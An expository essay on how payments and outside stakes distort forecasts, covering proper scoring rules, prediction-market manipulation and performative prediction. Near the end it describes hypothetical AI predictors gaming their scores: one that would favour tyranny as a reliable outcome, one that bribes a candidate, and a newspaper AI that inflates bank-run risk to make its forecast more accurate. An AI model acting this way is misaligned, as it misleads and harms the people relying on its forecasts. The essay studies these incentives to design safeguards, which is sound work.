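In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument about betting. Suppose someone would rather stay at home than go to the theatre, but would go for a gain of more than $4. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes would gain her $5, so she takes it and goes. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 if she goes would gain her only $2, so she refuses it. She takes only one of the bets even though both have the same odds, so no single price per dollar of payout can represent her probability of going.

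Levi argued that someone betting on her own choice would pay a full dollar for a contract that pays $1 if she chooses the option she prefers, because she could choose that option and get her dollar back. She would then assign probability 1 to that option and 0 to every other. But Levi thought that an option she is certain not to choose isn't open to her, so she would have nothing left to decide.

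Rabinowicz replies that she may be willing to buy the contract and act on it, but unwilling to buy it if she doubts that she will follow through. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if he might not change lanes. Rabinowicz agrees that bets can't normally measure the probabilities people assign to their own acts, since offering someone a bet changes what they are likely to do. He concludes that these probabilities exist but don't always match betting prices.

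Rabinowicz also suggests a bet that would not influence her choice. She agrees to trade a contract on her own act at a fixed price, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If she has no idea which, and judges the agreement by its worse side, she will accept only a price equal to her probability of doing the act. Tossing a coin to choose the side would not work, because her average gain would be zero at any price. He admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain.

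Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that he and Spohn called probabilities for one's own choices useless for deciding, but never contradictory in themselves. Rabinowicz thinks they can be useful, for example by showing which options aren't worth much thought. James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis, and Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts many of the main arguments for it. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to the special way people know their own present states of mind.

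Settling this dispute wouldn't protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, because the seller can predict the buyer's choice whether or not the buyer can. Asking someone to bet on her own behaviour is also a risky way for an outsider to forecast it, because the bet gives her a reason to change what she does.

### Side bets on whether the predictor was right

In Ahmed's "Newcomb Insurance", a chooser makes a second bet after choosing his boxes but before opening them. The open box is empty, and the closed one contains $100 if the predictor expected him to take it alone. He must then bet on her accuracy. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another of Schwarz's posts, gives the combined results:

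| Choice and side bet | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The side bet gives a chooser who trusts the predictor a reason to do what she expected, because he knows he will later bet on her being right. If he thinks she expected him to take one box, he should take one even by causal reasoning, because he gets $125 instead of $25. In the original problem, causal reasoning would have led him to take both.

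He could also guarantee himself $75 by taking one box and betting that she was wrong. Taking one box and betting that she was right pays more on average if she is right more than 75 percent of the time.

Ahmed sees a problem for causal reasoners, who object to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because taking both always pays more. In the insurance case, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right always pays $50 less than taking both and betting that she was wrong. Schwarz replies that the chooser never makes both decisions at once. When he chooses his boxes, he can't control how he will bet later, and when he bets, he has already chosen his boxes. This explains his behaviour, but he still does worse than he could have with a different pair of choices.

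An outsider who cannot predict anyone can also profit from the chooser's changing beliefs. *Dutch-Booking CDT* adds a side bet to the story about Death, without Ahmed's coin. While choosing a city, the traveller can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. He thinks he has an even chance of surviving, so he expects a net gain of 0.5 and buys the bet. Right after choosing, he expects Death to have foreseen his choice, so he sells the bet back for 0.5. He has paid 1 and received 0.5, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

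The author later revised this argument. A commenter discussing the original objected that a side bet can change the decision being bet on. The outsider might avoid this by keeping her bets too small to affect the traveller's choice, but then her profit would also be small.

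## How outside stakes change what a predictor reports

A side bet on someone's own choice can change that choice. When a predictor has no influence over the event, a side bet matters less, and in the simplest case it doesn't change her report at all. Suppose her employer pays her $100 minus a Brier penalty of 100(r − y)², where r is her report and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She also holds a contract that pays $10,000 if it rains. If she believes that rain has probability q, her expected total is

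100 − 100(r − q)² − 100q(1 − q) + 10,000q.

Her report appears only in the second term, so she does best by setting r equal to q. If she believes the probability is 0.70, the contract is worth $7,000 to her on average, whatever she reports.

The same holds for every proper scoring rule and for a side bet of any size. Armantier and Treich (2010) observe in *Eliciting Beliefs* that a proper rule stays proper when a fixed sum is added to the payoff for one outcome. Chen, Gao and colleagues make the same point in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* about a prediction market trader with a stake in the event.

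This result requires three conditions. The predictor must value every dollar equally, however rich she is. Her report must affect nothing except her pay for accuracy. And she must be unable to affect the event she is predicting. This last condition holds in all the cases below.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

Most people are risk averse, so an extra dollar matters less to them when they are rich. Write u′(w) for the value of one extra dollar to someone with wealth w. If a predictor with a Brier reward raises her report slightly, her pay goes up in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens and goes down in proportion to r if it doesn't. Her best report is the one at which these two effects balance:

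q(1 − r) × u′(wealth if it happens) = (1 − q)r × u′(wealth if it does not).

Rearranged, this gives the odds she reports:

r/(1 − r) = [q/(1 − q)] × [u′(wealth if it happens)/u′(wealth if it does not)].

Armantier and Treich derived this condition for every proper scoring rule, so switching to another one doesn't help.

A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Suppose a predictor will have $200,000 if the event happens and $100,000 if it doesn't, and believes the chance is 0.50. The formula gives odds of 1 × 1/2, so she reports about 1/3. With a $100 Brier reward, an honest report would pay her $75 either way. A report of 1/3 pays $55.56 if the event happens and $88.89 if it doesn't. In effect, she uses the scoring rule as insurance, giving up $19.44 if she ends up richer to gain $13.89 if she ends up poorer,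 when each dollar is worth twice as much to her.

How far the report moves depends on how much the event changes her total wealth. With logarithmic utility and a small reward, the reports are:

| Wealth if the event happens, compared with wealth if it does not | Report at a belief of 0.10 | At 0.50 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| The same | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
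| 10 percent more | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Twice as much | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Ten times as much | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

A forecaster with a modest side bet therefore reports a probability close to the one they believe, but a homeowner who would lose half her wealth in a flood does not. If she thinks a flood has a 10 percent chance, she reports 18 percent, because the higher report pays her more if the flood happens, which is when she needs the money.

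Armantier and Treich point out that traders under a market scoring rule have a stake in the event even without a side bet, because each trader pays the previous trader's score. A risk-averse trader who disagrees with the current price takes on risk by moving it, so she stops before the price reaches her own belief.

### Why small payments are not enough

Bruno de Finetti relied on rewards small enough that risk hardly matters, an idea he called the "hypothesis of rigidity". Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that this approach also requires that the expert's other wealth not depend on the event. In the example above, the predictor still reports about 1/3 if her reward is one cent, because her wealth still doubles when the event happens.

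Kadane and Winkler gave a fuller analysis in 1988, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It compares scoring rules with two other ways to measure a belief. One asks what price the expert would put on a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. The other uses lotteries, and looks for the known chance of a prize that the expert finds exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if the event happens. The results are:

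| Method | Values every dollar equally | Risk averse, no other stake | Risk averse, with another stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Honest | Honest | Can be distorted |
| Scoring rule or promissory note | Honest | Nearly honest if payments are small | Can be distorted |

Armantier and Treich show that small payments need not produce honest reports even when the expert has no other stake. This seems to contradict the middle column, but they assume she has no other wealth. Suppose her utility is logarithmic and she believes an event has probability 0.80. With no other wealth, she reports about 0.695 whether the maximum reward is $1 or $1,000, because the reward always makes up her entire wealth. If she also has $10,000 in the bank and can earn at most $100, she reports 0.799. So for most real forecasters, small payments remove the distortion that comes from the reward itself, but not the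 distortion from other stakes.

Extreme caution can make a report uninformative. In *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) consider a predictor who cares only about the worst outcome. Regardless of her beliefs, she picks the report that pays the same whatever happens, which is 0.50 under Brier's rule.

### Fair odds are not always beliefs

The same problem affects anyone who tries to infer beliefs from betting odds. In 1990 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued that the odds a person considers fair can obey the laws of probability and still differ from her degrees of belief, because money may be worth more to her in some outcomes than in others.

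Currencies give a simple example. Suppose that next year a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and that people settle their bets once the rate is known. Two people each consider $1/3 a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if the rate is 100. They also both consider 50 yen a fair price for a contract that pays 100 yen in the same case. Their beliefs could still be different:

- Keiko lives in Japan, measures her wealth in yen and believes the chance is 1/2. On the dollar contract she stands to gain or lose about 67 yen, which is fair at even odds.
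- Dan lives in the United States, measures his wealth in dollars and believes the chance is 1/3. On the yen contract he stands to gain 50 cents or lose 25 cents, which is fair when losing is twice as likely.

Further bets in either currency would not separate the predictor's belief from the value it places on money, because every bet depends on the product of the two. Nau and McCardle (1991) likewise describe the probabilities implied by market prices as products of probabilities and marginal utilities, and they treat a person's beliefs and utilities as inseparable.

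This makes it harder to infer what a predictor thinks will happen from the odds she considers fair. The inference is safe for small bets on events that hardly affect her life, such as a football match between two foreign teams, but much less safe for wars and financial crises, where the forecast usually matters more. The Dutch book theorem still holds, because it shows only that inconsistent prices allow a sure profit.

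### When the predictor chooses her own side bet

A risk-averse predictor who can bet freely at a market price has no reason to report anything except that price. If the price is p, she keeps buying contracts until one more would no longer be worth having:

q(1 − p) × u′(wealth if it happens) = (1 − q)p × u′(wealth if it does not).

This is the equation for her best report, with p in place of r, so once she has finished trading, her best report is p, whatever she believes.

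Suppose the market price is 0.50 and two forecasters each have $10,000, logarithmic utility and a small reward for accuracy. One believes the probability is 0.60 and stakes $2,000 on the event, which leaves him with $12,000 if it happens and $8,000 if it doesn't. The other believes it is 0.70 and stakes $4,000, for $14,000 or $6,000. Both then report 0.50. Their employer learns nothing from the reports that she couldn't have learned from the market price, although she could learn a lot by asking how much each forecaster had bet.

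Limiting the side bet restores some of the information. If neither forecaster can stake more than $2,000, the second one reports 0.61, which is at least on the right side of the market price. Armantier and Treich found the same pattern in a model where the predictor can bet only on the event, up to a fixed sum. Over a middle range of beliefs, her report stays at the odds of the side bet, and outside that range it changes with her belief. In their laboratory experiment, people hedged in this direction but less than the theory predicts.

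A predictor who values every dollar equally would stake as much as the market allowed and still report honestly. So risk aversion is what makes a betting predictor's report uninformative. A risk-averse predictor may still look perfectly calibrated if the market price is perfectly calibrated.

### When the report itself brings in money

Even a risk-neutral predictor misreports if someone pays her for a higher number. A company that sells flu vaccine earns more when the flu forecast is high, and a forecaster who has contracts to sell will get more for them if her published number raises their price. A bookmaker may also post odds he doesn't believe to suit his customers' preferences.

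Let a be the size of the Brier reward and g the outside gain for raising the report from 0 to 1. The part of her expected income that depends on the report is

gr − a(r − q)².

This is highest at

r = q + g/(2a),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a = $100 and g = $20, she reports 0.10 above her belief. The exaggeration costs her 100 × 0.10² = $1 in expected score and brings in 20 × 0.10 = $2.

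She always exaggerates at least a little, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the lie and so is tiny for small lies. A lie of 0.01 costs her one cent and earns her 20 cents. A larger reward reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The employer has to raise the reward tenfold, to $1,000, to cut the exaggeration from 0.10 to 0.01.

If the employer knows g, she can subtract 0.10 from the report, or deduct gr from the predictor's pay to cancel the outside payment. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, describe a general version of the second method by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, in which the payment rule and the expert's own interest combine to form a proper scoring rule. They note that this works only if the organiser knows the expert's interest and can afford to compensate for it. If the employer knows only that someone is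 paying the predictor $20 in one direction or the other, a report of 0.60 could mean a belief of either 0.50 or 0.70.

Many outside gains depend on a threshold. Suppose the predictor gets a $5 bonus if her forecast is at least 0.50, perhaps because a client will then act on it. With the same $100 reward, she reports exactly 0.50 whenever her belief is between about 0.28 and 0.50. At a belief of 0.30, the lie costs her $4 and earns her $5. Below 0.28 she tells the truth, because reaching the threshold would cost more than the bonus. A cluster of forecasts at or just above a number that triggers a decision is therefore a sign that the predictor may be misreporting.

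### A trader who pays to be believed

In a market, other people can respond to a trader whose motives they suspect. Chen, Gao and colleagues study a market with a logarithmic scoring rule and two traders, who each have one private clue, either good or bad. Alice, who might be a vaccine maker, moves first and profits from a high final price. Bob sees her report, combines it with his own clue and sets the final price.

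In one of their examples, scaled up here to b = $100, Alice gains $1 for each percentage point of the final price. The event has a 64% chance of happening if her clue is good and a 54% chance if it is bad. Bob's final price is ten points higher if he believes her clue is good than if he believes it is bad, so she gains $10 more.

Bob can't take her reports at face value. If he did, Alice would report 0.64 after a bad clue, at an expected cost of only $2.10 in the market. But she can prove that her clue is good by reporting something higher than 0.64:

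| Alice's report | Expected cost if her clue is bad | Expected cost if her clue is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | $2.10 | $0 |
| 0.747 | $10.00 | $2.80 |

If Alice has a bad clue, reporting 0.747 would cost her as much as she could gain by fooling Bob, so she has no reason to do it. If she has a good clue, she thinks the event more likely, so the same report costs her only $2.80, which is worth it to gain $10. Bob therefore treats 0.747 as proof of a good clue and 0.54 as a sign of a bad one. His final price reflects both clues exactly, even when Alice's report is too high. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take degrees that would not be worthwhile for less able ones. A degree can therefore prove ability even if it teaches nothing.

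This works only if the highest report Alice would be willing to make with a good clue is at least as high as the highest she would make with a bad one. The condition always holds when the two traders' clues are independent, but it can fail when they are related. In another example, when Alice's clue is bad, Bob's is nearly always good, and the event is then almost certain not to happen. If both clues were good, the event would be certain to happen. Alice therefore has most to gain from seeming to have a good clue when hers is bad, and no report she would be willing to make with a good clue would distinguish it from a bad one.

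Even when the condition holds, the traders may settle into a pattern in which Alice reports the same number after either clue and some of her information is lost. Chen and colleagues don't prove that real traders would settle into the informative pattern instead, but they give reasons to expect it. For example, the informative pattern gives the traders a higher total payoff when Alice's outside gain rises ever faster with the price.

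Alice's outside interest causes more trouble when Bob knows only the probability that she has it. Without the interest, she reports 0.64 after a good clue, but with it she can now make the same report after a bad clue, at a cost of $2.10. Chen and colleagues prove that if the interest is large enough, Bob can't always tell these two cases apart, however small the probability that she has it. The theorem doesn't imply that much information is lost. If only one trader in a hundred has such an interest, Bob can treat a report of 0.64 as almost certainly honest. Disclosure still helps, because an interest can do less harm when everyone knows about it than when people only suspect it.

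The outside interest can also be in another market. Chen and colleagues describe a model by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami in which Alice trades in one market before Bob trades in a related one. She can mislead him in the first and then profit by correcting his mistake in the second.

### Slowing the manipulator down

Alice at least cares about her losses in the market. Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who doesn't, such as an assistant professor up for tenure who wants a market to predict many citations for his paper. He has no information of his own, and trades before a single honest trader. The result depends on what she suspects:

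- If she knows who he is, she ignores his trade and sets the price from her own clue.
- If she thinks he might be a manipulator, he pretends to have good news, but not always the best possible news, because too many claims of that kind would give him away.
- If she has no suspicion, he pretends to have the best possible news and she believes him.

For the last case, Huang and Shoham propose a limit on how far each trade can move the price. Traders take turns, and a trader who moves the price by less than the limit has finished revealing what she knows. The manipulator keeps pushing the price up by the full amount, so he is usually the last to finish. The organiser can therefore stop the market when only one trader has not finished, and use the price at that point.

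In their simulations, with two to four traders and 100 possible clues each, this method reduced the error by as much as 90 percent. With two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator finished last more than 80 percent of the time in most settings. The method helped little when honest traders also tended to have very good news, because that made them look like manipulators. Too small a limit sometimes made the price less accurate, because honest traders also had to use their full limit, which revealed nothing.

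The simulations assume that honest traders think only about their current trade and that the manipulator acts like an honest trader with the best news. A manipulator who knew about the stopping rule could claim slightly less favorable news and finish early, leaving an honest trader to trade last, so trade limits seem more useful against someone who doesn't expect them.

### Paying in lottery tickets

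To correct for a predictor's risk aversion, the employer can pay her in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of money, so that a better score gives her a better chance of winning. If she wants the prize, she will try to maximise that chance however cautious she is about money, and under a proper scoring rule the best way to do so is to report honestly.

Tickets don't cancel an outside stake, because the prize may be worth more to the predictor in one outcome. For the predictor whose wealth doubles if the event happens, a small cash prize is worth half as much in that case. If she believes the event has a probability of 0.50, her best report is therefore about 1/3, the same as with cash. Armantier and Treich note that the method works if the organiser can pay everything in tickets, including the gains from the side bet. An organiser can do this in a laboratory, but hardly when the stake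 depends on an election or a flood. Chambers and colleagues warn that even without outside stakes, tickets can perform worse in practice than ordinary scoring rules.

The employer could instead pay cash and correct the report afterwards. Chambers and colleagues show that for two standard families of utility functions, an observer can calculate the predictor's belief from her report. They also give a two-step procedure in which the predictor truthfully reveals first her degree of risk aversion and then her belief. But correcting for an outside stake requires knowing its size. A report of 1/3 could come from someone who believes 1/3 and has no stake, or from someone who believes 1/2 and whose wealth would double if the event happened. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no method can guarantee an unbiased measurement when the stakes are hidden, even if the observer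 knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

Armantier and Treich also suggest considering forecasts with no reward for accuracy. An unpaid forecaster can't use her reward as insurance, so her report may be less biased, although it is likely to be noisier. Removing the reward won't help if she gains from the report itself, because she then has no reason to be honest.

### Experts who care about the decision

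The expert's stake is often in the decision that follows from the forecast. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks climate scientists about the chance of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the scientists may have ties to construction companies, and others may own property that would lose value if the city built barriers nearby.

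They proved that no payment scheme with a limited budget can fully remove the effect of such interests, unless the city ignores the forecasts. The spending can always be wrong by at least an amount proportional to

(total outside interest/budget for paying experts) × (sensitivity of the decision to the forecasts).

Suppose the city spends $10 million times the reported probability, and its only expert gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar it spends. Raising his report from 0 to 1 would then earn him $10,000. If the city offers him a Brier reward of up to $100,000, the formula for r above shows that he exaggerates by 10,000/200,000, or 0.05, so the city spends $500,000 too much.

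Doubling the budget would halve the error. Halving the city's response to the forecast would cut the error to a quarter of its size, because the expert would have less reason to lie and each lie would have less effect. But the city would then also respond less to honest warnings.

The city could also consult more people. If ten experts share the same $100,000 and the city uses their average forecast, the one with the outside interest still exaggerates by 0.05, but this adds only $50,000 to spending. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that each expert then earns less for accuracy and may put less work into the forecast. They also design a scheme that concentrates the rewards where a small change in the forecasts has the largest effect on the decision. For a family of decision rules made up of straight-line pieces, the scheme comes close to the smallest error that any scheme can guarantee.

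A large enough budget can remove the distortion completely if the outside interest is a bribe. Suppose a construction company makes 5 cents of profit on each dollar the city spends, and offers the single expert a tenth of a cent per dollar. If he believes the chance of a hurricane is 0.50, the city would spend $5 million without the bribe. The results depend on the city's budget:

| Maximum reward for the expert | Extra spending | Company's extra profit | Cost of the bribe |
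|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,500 |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $5,050 |

With the larger reward, the company is better off not offering the bribe, and the expert reports honestly. The company would have to pay the expert for every dollar the city spends, including the $5 million the city would have spent anyway, and would get little extra business in return. The company breaks even on the bribe when the reward is about $500,000. But if the company could guess the honest figure and paid only for spending above it, a small bribe would still be profitable, whatever the city's budget.

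## When the predictor or a bettor can change the outcome

A forecaster who can influence an event has a reason to interfere even without a side bet, because pay for accuracy is higher when events are easier to predict. Suppose her employer pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier penalty. If she reports the true chance q, the deduction averages $1,000q(1 − q), which is $250 at 0.50 and $90 at 0.90. Moving the chance from 0.50 to either 0.90 or 0.10 therefore raises her average pay by $160.

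Now suppose she also owns 5,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. Raising the chance by 0.40 adds $2,000 to their expected value, and she now cares which way the event goes:

| Change in the chance | Gain in accuracy pay | Gain on 5,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | $10 | $500 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | $70 | $500 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | $160 | $2,000 |
| 0.50 to 0.10 | $160 | −$2,000 |

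Whether she interferes depends on the money and effort required and the risk of punishment. If moving the chance from 0.50 to 0.90 costs $100, her accuracy pay alone makes it worthwhile. If it costs $1,000, she does it only for the profit on her contracts. Either way, she does best to report the new probability honestly, so her record looks better than if she had left the event alone.

### Why a bettor may prefer a surprise

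A bettor who can cause an event earns the most when the market price implies it is unlikely. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* gives the example of a market on whether its author, Lsusr, will publish a blog post tomorrow. A writer who doesn't care either way can buy whichever side is cheaper and then make it win. If it would take $500 to change the writer's plans, the market works only while nobody can make more than $500 from it.

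Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, someone who can make an event certain can win the most the operator can lose. An operator who risks $1,000 when the price starts at 0.50 would risk about $6,600 if the same market started at 0.01.

A commenter on the essay showed that the price may never settle. The writer buys a contract for $1 that pays $100 if the post appears. Other traders notice and bid the price up to $99. The writer can now sell for a $98 profit without writing the post, and the traders who bought at $99 will have forecast wrongly.

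Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a forecasting system built to be accurate, and it describes incentives for both the predictor and bettors to change the outcome. In the excerpts quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, one worry is that permanent tyranny would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Another is that traders in a prediction market would profit from any unexpected event they could arrange, such as flooding the streets with jelly beans.

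### Traders who vote on the outcome

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study a market in which the traders decide the result. Alice and Bob each receive a private clue, either 0 or 1, about something such as the quality of a university course. The market opens at 0.50 and uses a market scoring rule. Alice trades first, and there is a known chance that Bob won't trade after her. Then both vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and each contract pays the average vote in dollars ($0, $0.50 or $1). If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his clue. Anyone who has traded casts the vote that pays them the most.

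Suppose Alice raises the price to p. She now gains from a high average, so Bob knows she will vote 1. Under Brier's rule he has two good plans:

- He votes 1 and moves the price to 1, which earns him (1 − p)².
- He votes 0 and moves the price to 0.50, which earns him (p − 0.50)².

The first plan pays more if p is below 0.75, and the two plans pay the same at 0.75, so Alice stops there and Bob joins her. If the market pays $1,000 per Brier point, she makes $187.50 and he makes $62.50, whatever their clues were. Chakraborty and Das call this a collusive equilibrium, although the two never have to speak to each other. Her price shows only which way she thinks Bob's clue probably points.

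If Bob almost certainly won't trade, Alice does better by forecasting his honest vote. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that his clue is 1 and a 98 percent chance that he won't trade. She plans to vote 1 herself, so she sets the price at the average vote she expects, (1 + 0.98 × 0.75)/2, or about 0.87. Anyone who knows how the two clues are related can usually work out Alice's clue from the price.

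With these beliefs, the informative equilibrium requires at least a 95.4 percent chance that Bob stays out. For the three scoring rules that Chakraborty and Das compare, the required chance is never below 80 percent, so a modest chance that both traders will trade is enough for collusion. In both equilibria, the closing price is exactly right whenever Bob trades, because he chooses it together with his vote, so an accurate closing price isn't evidence that the traders knew anything about the course.

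The model gives each trader half the control over the result, far more than a voter has in a large election. It also assumes there is no penalty for voting either way. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, consider two employees who bet on their own project and decide each week how hard to work. If working hard leaves them better or worse off overall, by an amount within certain limits, they work as hard as they would have without the market and report honestly. If they don't care how hard they work, the market may lead them to slack off and misreport.

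### Paying people not to sabotage

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for "principal-aligned" payment schemes, which never reward someone for harming the organiser. For one forecaster, a bonus can be enough. Suppose a company pays her the $1,000 Brier reward plus $1,000 if a product launch succeeds. The bonus doesn't change her best report, and her expected pay becomes 1,000(1 + q²), which rises with q, so she can never gain by making success less likely.

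A market with many traders is more expensive to protect. Suppose an employee sees a price of 0.90 for a successful launch. He moves the price to zero, sabotages the launch and makes $810 under Brier's rule. To cancel that gain, the company has to offer him a $900 bonus for success, which is worth $810 to him when the launch has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. It must make the same offer to everyone who could ruin the launch, so with 50 such employees, the bonuses could cost up to $45,000. The subsidy for an ordinary market scoring rule doesn't grow with the number of traders.

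Shi and colleagues proved that with n participants, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case cost roughly n times as much as one that ignores sabotage. A company whose staff already have a large stake in its success may not need to pay extra, but a public market on terrorist attacks can't rely on its participants having such a stake.

### Forecasts that decide what gets done

A forecaster can also change the outcome simply by forecasting, if someone uses her numbers to make a decision. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A really has a 0.50 chance and plan B a 0.25 chance. The company pays an expert a $1,000 Brier reward for his forecast of the plan it adopts:

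| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan adopted | Expert's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | $750.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | $812.50 |

The expert earns more by lying about A, because B's failure is easier to predict. His forecast for B is correct, and nobody will find out that his forecast for A was false. If success is worth $1 million, the company loses $250,000 on average, while he gains $62.50. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can strictly reward one expert for honesty about the options she rejects.

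Decision markets have the same problem. Traders bet on how well each option would work, and the exchange cancels all bets on the options that the decision-maker rejects. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that this can make manipulation free. A trader who pushes down the price of option A gets his money back if the decision-maker then rejects A.

One solution is for the company to choose at random, adopting the better-looking plan 95 percent of the time and the other plan 5 percent of the time, and to divide the expert's score by the probability of the choice it made. The score for a forecast about the unlikely plan would then be multiplied by 20 whenever the company adopted that plan. On average both forecasts would count equally, whichever plan looked better, so the expert would gain nothing by steering the choice. But the company would have to adopt the plan it thought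 was worse one time in 20, and if the decision were important, it might break its promise to choose at random.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, suggest giving or selling the expert shares in the result instead. Suppose the company offers him 1,000 shares that each pay $1 if the adopted plan succeeds. The first costs almost nothing, and the price rises steadily to $1 for the last. He keeps buying until the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth:

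| Recommendation | Shares he buys | Total cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, chance 0.50 | 500 | $125.00 | $250.00 | $125.00 |
| Plan B, chance 0.25 | 250 | $31.25 | $62.50 | $31.25 |

He recommends the better plan, and the company can infer its chance of success from the number of shares he buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every payment scheme that reliably produces honest recommendations works this way. But if a project could end in many ways, the company learns only its average value from the purchase. If the company also rewards him for stating the risk of a disaster correctly, he will sometimes be tempted to recommend a more predictable plan instead of the better one.

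If the company consults several experts, it also mustn't let them bet against the project, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. An ordinary prediction market doesn't meet this condition, because people can bet either way.

Boeken and colleagues found that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the company knows that its options differ by at least some minimum amount. Suppose the company pays the expert $1,000 for success and a Brier reward of up to $200. He expects $650 from honest forecasts that lead to plan A, and $412.50 from steering the company to plan B. Under B, he expects $12.50 more for accuracy but $250 less for success, because B is less likely to succeed.

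### Predictors who compete

A company can get honest predictions from two predictors by paying each one her own score minus the other's. A more predictable plan raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the company towards it. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that this competition can overcome the impossibility result for a single predictor.

In one version, the company believes the higher of the two forecasts for each plan. Suppose one predictor lies and gives plan A a 0.20 chance, while the other honestly gives it 0.50. The company still adopts A, and the liar loses $90 on average to her rival. If she instead exaggerates plan B's chance to 0.60, the company adopts B and she loses $122.50. But the company has to commit to believing the higher forecast, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the company may be unwilling to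 ignore half of what the predictors tell it when they disagree.

A commenter on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* proposed a simpler way to split the work between two predictors with the same information. One recommends a plan and receives a share of the result. The other forecasts how that plan will turn out and is rewarded for accuracy. This seems easier to run because the forecaster has no say in which plan is chosen.

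Much of this research is about AI systems that would only make predictions. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses competition between predictors to identify which possible outcomes matter to a decision. In the same paper, language models produced a small set of tests that let a weaker judge evaluate computer code accurately.

Competition between predictors doesn't help if they can do more than predict. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a commenter imagined an election that everyone expected Bob to win. One predictor forecasts a win for Alice and bribes Bob to drop out. The author agreed that this could happen, but replied that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

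### Forecasts that change events by being published

A published forecast can change an event even if nobody has promised to act on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI reports p, the chance of a run becomes

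f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if publishing it makes it correct. Here there are three: 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. If the AI reports 0.30, the real chance is only about 0.25. A proper scoring rule should ideally lead it to one of the fixed points, but under Brier's rule it does best to announce that a run is certain:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
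|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The AI exaggerates the risk of a bank run because the extra panic makes a run easier to predict, which more than makes up for the small error in its forecast. Even if it had to choose a fixed point, it would have no reason to prefer the one where the bank probably survives.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the square root of the summed squared errors averaged 0.10.

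For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can bring the best report as close to the truth as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But these rules require very uneven stakes, such as millions of dollars for accuracy when the forecast is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

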